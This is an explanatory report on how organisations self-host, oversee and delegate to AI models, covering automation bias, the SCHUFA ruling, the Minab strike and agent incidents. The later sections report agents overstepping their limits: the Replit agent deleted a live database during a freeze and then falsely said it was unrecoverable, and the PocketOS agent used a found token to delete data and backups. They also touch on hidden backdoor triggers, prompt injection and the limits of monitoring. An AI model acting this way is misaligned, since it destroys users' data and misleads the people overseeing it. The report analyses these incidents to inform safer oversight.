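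The evaluators called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual cyber tests, and estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber score from the 41 exploit tasks alone. They also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability. Ordinary customers get the American models with safeguards on, so a security team that wanted help testing its own network might find the gap between them and Kimi K3 much smaller in practice. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it attempting any of the attacks, so an organisation hosting it would have to add its own restrictions.

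None of this shows how well Kimi K3 would sort payments. Suppose that a self-hosted model finds 86 of the invented bank's 100 criminal payments, against 90 for the hosted one. The bank would miss four more a day, or 1,460 a year. With the hosted model and only the points system as a fallback, it would miss an extra 40 on each day that the model was unavailable. The totals are equal at

1,460 ÷ 40 = 36.5 days a year.

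If the bank expected shorter interruptions than that, it would miss more criminal payments with a self-hosted model than with an external one. It might still self-host to keep its payment data private or to stop the model changing without notice.

#### The machines

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for large models. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 a chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million. The invented bank would spend about $7,300 a year on input to a hosted model at $1 per million tokens, so buying these machines just to sort payments would be foolish.

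A smaller model might be enough. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier. The bank could run one on a desktop computer, though it would want a second computer as a backup.

Renting machines instead of buying them would leave some control with their owner. The model's developer also keeps some control through the licence. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so a bank's lawyers would need to read the terms before its engineers installed the model.

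### What the weights don't reveal

An organisation that holds a model's weights can test the model as often as it likes and be sure that nobody has changed it, but it can't tell from the weights how the developer trained it. Training makes many small adjustments to each weight as the model processes text, and the published weight is the total of those adjustments. Different adjustments can produce the same total, just as 5 plus 7 and 4 plus 8 both make 12. The file containing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights doesn't list the documents used to train the model.

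Developers of open-weight models often don't publish such a list either. *Project Greenhouse*, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, explains that without one, an organisation can't confirm that the developer had a licence for the training text or left out private data. A Chinese model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre will still deny it on a computer with no internet connection. A hidden trigger of the kind planted in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment would also remain after self-hosting. Further training can correct the behaviour an organisation tests for, but good results on those tests don't show that nothing else is wrong.

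Secret training data also make tests harder to interpret. If the invented bank tested a model on published examples of money laundering, the model might do well because its training data included those examples and their answers. It could then do worse on new payments. The bank's own old payments would make a more reliable test, provided they had never been public.

Hosted models also have unknown provenance, since their developers rarely disclose full training data, and customers don't even get the weights. Unknown provenance is therefore a reason to test an open-weight model carefully, but it doesn't favour a hosted model from the same developer.

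### The politics of Chinese weights

American companies such as Meta were the first to publish powerful open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead in doing so. An organisation that relies on their releases is exposed to decisions by two governments. China could stop its companies publishing future models. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that China might do so if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

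The United States was considering its own restrictions on these models in July 2026. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to regulate models' capabilities and use, but not their publication. It accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in an adversary's territory operates the model, but thought these rules shouldn't normally apply to American firms running public weights on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

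Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with free ones. The association's letter cited a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their live AI work on open-weight models.

*Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommends keeping a lawfully obtained copy of a model's weights and enough machines to run it, because a download site can close as suddenly as a hosted service. This protects an organisation if China stops publishing new models, but it wouldn't help a bank whose own regulator banned the model. The bank would still have a working copy but couldn't lawfully use it, so it would have to find a replacement, just as if a provider had cut it off.

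### Building one's own

*Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that training one of the most capable models of 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this may rise to $1–3 billion by late 2027. Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the development cost, and research staff for much of the rest. Very few organisations could pay this even once, and keeping up with the leading models requires training a new one regularly.

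It is much cheaper to match an old model. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years that makes 4.5 halvings, so a model that took $40 million of computing in 2023 would take

$40 million ÷ 2⁴·⁵ ≈ $1.8 million

in 2026, even before counting cheaper chips. An organisation content to stay about three years behind could therefore consider training its own, if it could find people who knew how.

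#### Project Greenhouse

A model for a single task costs even less. The *Project Greenhouse* team trained Gaggle, a model with 3.29 billion weights that only ranks search results. A keyword search finds 100 documents, and Gaggle scores each one for how well it answers the query. The main training run took about 1,600 chip-hours, or just over eight days on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $4,800, excluding the researchers' salaries and their other experiments.

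The team tested Gaggle on two groups of public search collections. Scores are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, up to a maximum of 1.

| Method | First group (5 collections) | Second group (7 collections) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| Gaggle | 0.641 | 0.547 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model | 0.653 | 0.572 |
| Perfect ordering of the same 100 documents | 0.789 | 0.735 |

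Gaggle performed almost as well as a far more expensive general model. On average it beat the specialised ranking models in the comparison, most of which started from another developer's open weights. Some of the test collections were similar to Gaggle's training data, which may have helped it. Gaggle can't summarise a document or answer a question.

The result is encouraging for the invented bank, whose model also only ranks. But *Project Greenhouse* could use public examples of documents that people had already judged for relevance. The bank has such judgements only for payments that the old model ranked highly, so it would first have to pay investigators to check thousands of payments from the bottom of the list.

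Gaggle is also less independent than "from scratch" suggests. The team used a public collection of web text called ClimbMix, training code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, relevance judgements partly from Microsoft, and Nvidia's chips. The developers of the text and code can't take back the team's copies, so the team depends on them less than it would on the provider of a hosted model. However, a government can restrict exports of new chips.

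#### National models

Countries that try to build their own models depend on others for much the same things. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have at least one foreign partner, usually American. The United Arab Emirates produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, but it relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. The European Union plans to build several very large AI computing centres with imported chips.

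A consortium in Britain is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and plans to release it in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should buy machines to run models, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt open-weight models to their own languages and needs for a few million each. A bank in a country that did this might eventually get a model under that country's law, though it would probably be some way behind the best models.

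A project can also still depend on outside models through its tools. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that companies which write their own software with AI coding agents own the code but depend on outside AI to produce it. If the invented bank used a hosted coding assistant to build its payment model, it could keep sorting payments without the assistant but might struggle to fix the software.

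### A hospital that bans outside models

A hospital might ban outside models to protect patients' records, block chatbots on its network, train its staff, and persuade nearly everyone to comply. It might also buy software from 40 suppliers for tasks such as patient records, dictation, appointment letters and billing. Klotz expects organisations to keep buying most regulated and mission-critical systems even as AI makes software cheaper to write, so the hospital would probably not replace these with its own.

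Suppose that each supplier has a 10% chance of adding a feature this year that sends data to an outside model, and that they decide independently. The chance that none of them does is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

On average, four would. The 10% is made up, but people in the Australian interviews described suppliers doing this. Some had switched on AI features in software the organisation had already approved, and mentions of AI could be "embedded in small text" in update notes. One interviewee complained that suppliers changed the model whenever they wanted and didn't say which one they were using. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues didn't interview anyone in health care, though hospitals buy some of the same office software.

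The hospital's network block won't stop these features if the supplier runs the software on its own servers. The hospital sends records to the supplier, as it always has, and the supplier's servers pass them to the model. The hospital sees an ordinary connection to a company it trusts.

The hospital could also lose access to a model it didn't know it relied on. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, businesses that used it through cloud companies lost access at the same time as everyone else. If the dictation supplier had built its product on Fable 5, the product would have stopped producing doctors' letters. The hospital wouldn't have been Anthropic's customer, so it would have had to wait for the supplier to explain why.

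The ban would still stop hundreds of staff pasting records into whichever chatbot they liked. To cover its suppliers as well, the hospital would have to ask each one which models its products use and where the data go. When contracts came up for renewal, the hospital could require notice before a supplier changed the model, and insist that new AI features stay off until it approved them.

Some suppliers would refuse, and the hospital might have to give way. Changing a records system can take years and disrupts every ward, so few hospitals would do it just to avoid a feature that summarises notes. If the hospital made an exception for that feature, it could at least limit which records the feature reads, and make sure doctors could still find what they needed in the full notes when the summaries stopped.

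## Advisory use and when advice becomes a decision

A doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's notes still chooses the treatment, so the hospital can truthfully say the model only advises. But if the summary omits an allergy and she has no time to open the full notes, the summary largely determines what she prescribes.

Advisory use depends on a person who can refuse the model's recommendations. That person needs time to examine the case, enough competence to judge it, information that doesn't come from the model, and freedom to disagree without a penalty. Someone who lacks even one of these may approve recommendations without deciding much themselves.

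### What it takes to refuse

An investigator at the invented bank needs 12 minutes to check a payment fully, which might include looking at linked accounts and ringing the customer. In two minutes he can read the model's explanation and judge whether it makes sense. Wrong recommendations often come with sensible explanations, so this quick check won't catch many of them.

More time won't help an investigator if everything he can look at comes from the model. Suppose the model's summary of a payment shows a regular customer paying a builder, but omits that the builder opened the account yesterday. The investigator could study that summary for an hour and still release the payment, so he needs to see the account records himself.

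He also needs to know what a suspicious account looks like, and people can lose such knowledge when a machine does the checking for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

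How free staff are to reject an algorithm's advice depends on their managers. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth expected staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guided its staff and didn't make coverage decisions. Both accounts could be true, because staff who make the decisions themselves may still follow the algorithm if they could lose their jobs for departing from it.

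Milder penalties may have a similar effect. The investigator can point to the recommendation if he follows the model and it is wrong, but he has to explain himself alone if he overrules it and the payment turns out to be criminal.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, is the standard account of this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects but may not know which are good. Some would be disastrous, so she can't pick at random. If a subordinate has studied the projects and wants roughly what she wants, she does best to accept his proposal. He then has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

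The boss learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. His proposal settles the matter when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

This gives a rough way to measure how much an advisory model decides in practice. A model always produces a recommendation, so *e* can be set to 1. If an investigator finds out the truth about a payment 80% of the time, the model has real authority in the other 20% of cases. If he finds out only 20% of the time, the model's share rises to 80%, even though his job title and right to refuse are unchanged.

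In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing makes no proposal. But language models usually give a fluent answer whether or not the evidence supports one, so the investigator can't assume that a recommendation is based on evidence just because the model made one.

Deferring to the model can be reasonable. A boss who knows nothing about the projects is right to follow an informed subordinate, and an investigator with two minutes may be right to follow a model that is usually correct. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. They think this can be useful, because a subordinate who expects less interference from his boss will work harder on his proposals. A payment model offers no such benefit, because it does the same work however closely anyone checks it.

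An adviser can also gain real authority by supplying the options. Suppose the model gives the investigator two options, releasing a payment or holding it for a day, and omits the best one, which is to ring the customer. He makes the final choice, but from an incomplete list. The order of the facts and the wording of the summary can also influence his choice.

Those who shaped the recommendation gain this authority. They include the bank's staff, who wrote the prompt, and the provider, which trained the model and may change it next month. An organisation can therefore make every formal decision itself and still give an outside company considerable influence over the results.

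### Whether people do better with AI advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments provided 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

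The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. People who were good at the task also seem to have been better at telling when the AI was wrong.

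Combinations performed worse mainly in tasks where people chose among options. The results looked better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of text, but these tasks made up only about a tenth of the comparisons, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the experiments also tested older, more specialised AI than today's language models.

The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. A hospital that must have a doctor decide should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, and by that comparison advice usually helps. A bank that could let the model act alone also has to consider whether its investigators would make the results worse than the model's alone.

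A medical trial of GPT-4 had similar results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage five written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual sources. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. Those doctors also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of their gain may have come from thinking for longer.

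#### Following bad advice

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable computer aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to flag. Students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed about 3%.

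Qazi and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of commission among doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases to diagnose with optional advice from GPT-4o. One group received correct advice throughout. For the other, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the bad advice caused the whole difference, it cost the doctors about

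14 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points

on each of the three cases.

The trial was small, and an error rate of half the cases is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show that doctors would have been better off without it. But 20 hours is more training than most staff will ever get, and it didn't prevent the errors.

#### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the human do worse. This may be one reason why, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's data, people working with an AI that outperformed them got worse results than the AI alone.

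Other people miss out on good advice because they leave out information the model needs or overlook its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Given the full descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. They often left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion when a model made it. A bank that measures only its model's accuracy could likewise overestimate how well its investigators perform when they use it.

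Advice can work better when people don't have to ask for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and showed a red alert for serious problems. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. At first they left more than a third of visits with a red alert unresolved, but this fell to about a fifth after the clinics trained and encouraged them to respond. OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, took part in the study and had an interest in the result.

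Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in these medical trials. Better models give better advice, but people won't necessarily get better at correcting it. Someone who sees a mistake once a month gets little practice at spotting them, and the earlier experiments suggest that people add least where the AI outperforms them.

People seem to distinguish between taking advice from an AI and letting it act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people in Britain and the United States three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. When participants later considered using the advisers for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of cases where the adviser would only give advice, and in 38% of cases where it would act for them.

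Participants in Park and colleagues' study most often chose the adviser that appealed to their own priorities but recommended the opposite of what those priorities favoured. This may reflect a healthy interest in another point of view. It could also make framing more powerful, because an adviser can sound sympathetic while recommending something a person wouldn't have chosen. The study measured hypothetical preferences about dilemmas with no right answer, so it couldn't test whether people chose good advisers.

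### Approving 10,000 recommendations a day

The invented bank might try to keep people in charge by requiring its 50 investigators to approve each of the model's recommendations to release or hold a payment. With 10,000 flagged payments a day, each investigator would have 2.4 minutes per payment in an eight-hour day.

If 100 of the recommendations are wrong, and a full check catches 80% of errors but a hurried one only 20%, then investigators who hurry catch 20 errors and approve the other 80. These 100 errors aren't the same as the 100 criminal payments in earlier examples, since holding an innocent payment is also an error.

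| Review | Wrong recommendations examined | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, hurriedly | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2,000 chosen at random, fully | 20 | 16 | 84 |
| 2,000 that include half the errors, fully | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| All 10,000, fully, with 250 investigators | 100 | 80 | 20 |

On these figures, checking every payment quickly is slightly better than checking a random fifth properly. Full checks become the better use of the investigators' time if the bank can pick out 2,000 payments that contain more than a quarter of the errors. It might choose large payments, or those on which two models disagree.

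The table assumes that investigators never reverse a correct recommendation. If they wrongly reversed 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, they would introduce 99 new errors while removing 20. Assuming all errors are equally serious, the hurried review does more harm than good once investigators wrongly reverse more than about one correct recommendation in 500.

The bank can't learn much about the quality of its reviews from how often investigators agree with the model. If investigators never reversed a correct recommendation, hurried ones would agree 99.8% of the time and thorough ones 99.2%. Both figures look like rubber-stamping, mainly because the model is right 99% of the time.

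A better test is to plant some wrong recommendations and see who notices, much as airports add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Of 100 planted errors, thorough investigators would catch about 80 and hurried ones about 20. The bank would have to remove any planted errors that investigators missed before they affected a real payment.

#### The 8,000 payments nobody opens

In the bank's original arrangement, investigators open 2,000 payments and decide what to do with each, so for those payments the model's ranking is only advice about where to look. The ranking determines the outcome for the 8,000 payments that nobody opens. A manager chose the cut-off and could change it, but no one judges the individual payments below it.

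The bank has therefore delegated four-fifths of its cases to the model while calling it advisory. This may be sensible, since its staff can't check everything, but the bank should make that choice knowingly. Checking a random sample of the 8,000 wouldn't let anyone refuse the others.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A European court has considered when a score that one company supplies and another uses counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan by a lender asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general description of its method, but kept the factors it used and their weights secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

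In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low.

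The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the duties that EU law attaches to automated decisions. The lender would have those duties but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority, and the court attached legal consequences to SCHUFA's real authority.

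Not every recommendation counts as a decision under the ruling. The rule covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals, such as refusing a loan. Holding a payment for an hour might not qualify. The court also didn't say how strong the reliance on a recommendation must be. A lender whose staff look at income, savings and the applicant's explanation, and often depart from the score, would have a good argument that it doesn't draw strongly on the score.

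The ruling does not necessarily make the provider of a language model responsible for what a bank does with it. SCHUFA chose the data and designed the score, whereas a bank that writes its own prompt and sends its own records to a model has arguably produced the score itself. The bank still could not rely on an investigator's signature alone to show that a person made the decision.

### The school in Minab

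On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts run as high as 175.

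At the time of the deadly strike on a school in Iran, the US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, which still included Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

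#### The outdated record

The best-supported finding is that the military relied on old data. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence, separate public entrances and a painted sports field, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. According to accounts of a preliminary military inquiry, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, used that entry to create coordinates without checking it against current images.

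An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. The information never reached the commanders.

Several people did review the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an even chance of spotting the school and worked independently, all five would miss it only

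0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time.

Reviewers who start from the same wrong record aren't independent, and five of them may be little better than one. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers. If their review relied on the old label, it couldn't have exposed the error.

They also had little time. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had only days to assess and approve the targets. The planning time claimed by Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, works out to about 14 seconds per strike. Review is separate from planning, and no published figure shows how long anyone spent reviewing Minab.

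Some people who might have asked questions were no longer there. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

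#### The dispute over Maven

It is much less certain that AI contributed to the strike. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, like the students in the flight simulator, they made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that all was well.

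Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In October, Sankar called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, Clubic reports. He thought human error was likely but deferred to the final report. Officials had told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

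In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that the base would probably have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that AI would have been less likely than the analysts to miss the school. An internet search could have found it. This is a reasonable argument that the military used too little automation. It is compatible with the claim that staff relied on Maven too much, because staff may assume that software is catching mistakes it could catch, when nobody has set it up to check for them.

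After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They may help, but only if they can access information such as the analyst's note from 2019, because checking the same database again would still show a naval base.

The mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. Maven may have added nothing to the old error in Minab, or it may have made the error harder to notice by presenting the site in a ranked list that looked as though someone had already checked it.

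Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the reviewers saw on their screens, and whether Maven proposed the site or passed on an entry from an older list. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part.

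In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the investigation until after the November midterm elections. Legal scholars cited in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) said the United States had not acknowledged the strike by late that month. Even the full report may not show what role Maven played. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, asked about an American strike in February 2024, a military spokesperson said the military couldn't tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

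## Delegated authority to decide or act

The hypothetical bank's model already decides what happens to the 8,000 payments a day that nobody opens, although the bank calls it an adviser. The bank could instead formally delegate this authority by giving the model written permission to decide those cases and stating what it may not do. Writing this down would at least force somebody to choose the limits.

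### The terms of a delegation

Delegations differ in four ways: which decisions they cover, how large each decision may be, whether the organisation can reverse a mistake, and who can withdraw the permission and how fast. The bank might let its model hold or release payments of up to £500, but never close an account. It would also need to limit totals, because a criminal who learned the rule could send £5,000 as ten payments of £500.

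A payment that a model wrongly holds is easier to put right than one it wrongly releases. The bank can release a held payment and apologise, but money sent by mistake may be gone within minutes. The bank could wait 24 hours before sending the money, but that helps only if someone notices the mistake within the day. Wrong releases are harder to notice because a money launderer won't report a payment that went through, as a customer would if their rent were stuck.

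Stopping a model can take much longer than noticing that something is wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

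Suppose that the bank's model goes wrong and the bank takes as long to stop it. If the model decides 1,000 payments an hour, averaging £200, and the bank can't recover one in ten of them, the most it could lose is

1,000 × £200 × 2.8 × 10% = £56,000.

Halving any of these numbers would halve the possible loss. The 24-hour wait would nearly eliminate it, provided the bank knew which 2,800 payments to stop and had someone on duty with the authority to stop them.

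### From approval to review afterwards

An organisation can involve people before the model acts, afterwards or only in some cases. These arrangements differ most when the person who should be checking is unavailable.

| Arrangement | What a person does | What happens if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Agrees before anything takes effect | Every case waits |
| Veto | May stop an action within a set time | Every action goes ahead |
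| Delegation within limits | Decides the cases outside the limits | Small cases go ahead and large ones wait |
| Review after the fact | Checks some finished cases | Every action goes ahead |

An organisation's use of a model is advisory only if a person must approve each case. If that person instead has a veto, the model may act whenever they say nothing, so it has delegated authority even though the same person sees the same cases.

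When people review AI agents' work after the fact, they may check very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected what AI companies have published about the agents they use in their own research. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records before people see any.

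Independent researchers have proposed a scale for how far AI automates AI research and development, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the results. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The scale measures how much of the work the AI does, not what it may do without asking, so a company could have all its work at AL4 and still require a person to approve every result.

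### Permission on paper and technical access

The bank could write in its prompt that the model must never release a payment above £500. If the payment system carries out whatever command the model sends, this limit depends on the model following the prompt, which it usually does. A payment system that itself rejects larger releases enforces the limit even when the model misinterprets the prompt or a fraudster's hidden instruction contradicts it.

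#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He had authorised the agent to write and change the app's code, but then declared a freeze during which it was to change nothing. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

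Lemkin hadn't realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. The agent was therefore able to delete real records throughout, and the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says Replit's platform offered no way to enforce it.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that he restored them manually and said he would challenge such a claim next time. Before granting an agent access, an organisation should find out from a source other than the agent whether it can undo the agent's actions.

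Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation matters most because it would have prevented this deletion however the agent interpreted its instructions. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

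#### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database in much the same way on 24 April 2026. It was using a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and stored its data with Railway, a cloud company. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent had a problem with its login details during a routine task and searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database's storage volume in nine seconds.

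PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. Railway's systems accepted it for almost any operation, including deletion, without requiring confirmation. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said he would never have stored the token had he known this. He had intended to authorise only changes to web addresses, but any person or program that could read the file containing the token could delete the company's data.

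Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that rental companies lost bookings and that some couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect cars. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS had a usable backup from three months earlier and began rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, during which they can be reversed.

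Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model. He had a point about the missing confirmation, but PocketOS had also chosen to run an agent on live systems and left a working token where the agent could read it. PocketOS and Lemkin were both lucky that a copy survived. A television company may have been less fortunate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, so the show couldn't air.

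### Who answers for the result

An organisation that delegates a decision to a model normally remains responsible to the people the decision affects. Air Canada unsuccessfully argued otherwise before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother had died in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page where the airline said it wouldn't consider claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price flights and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

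Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

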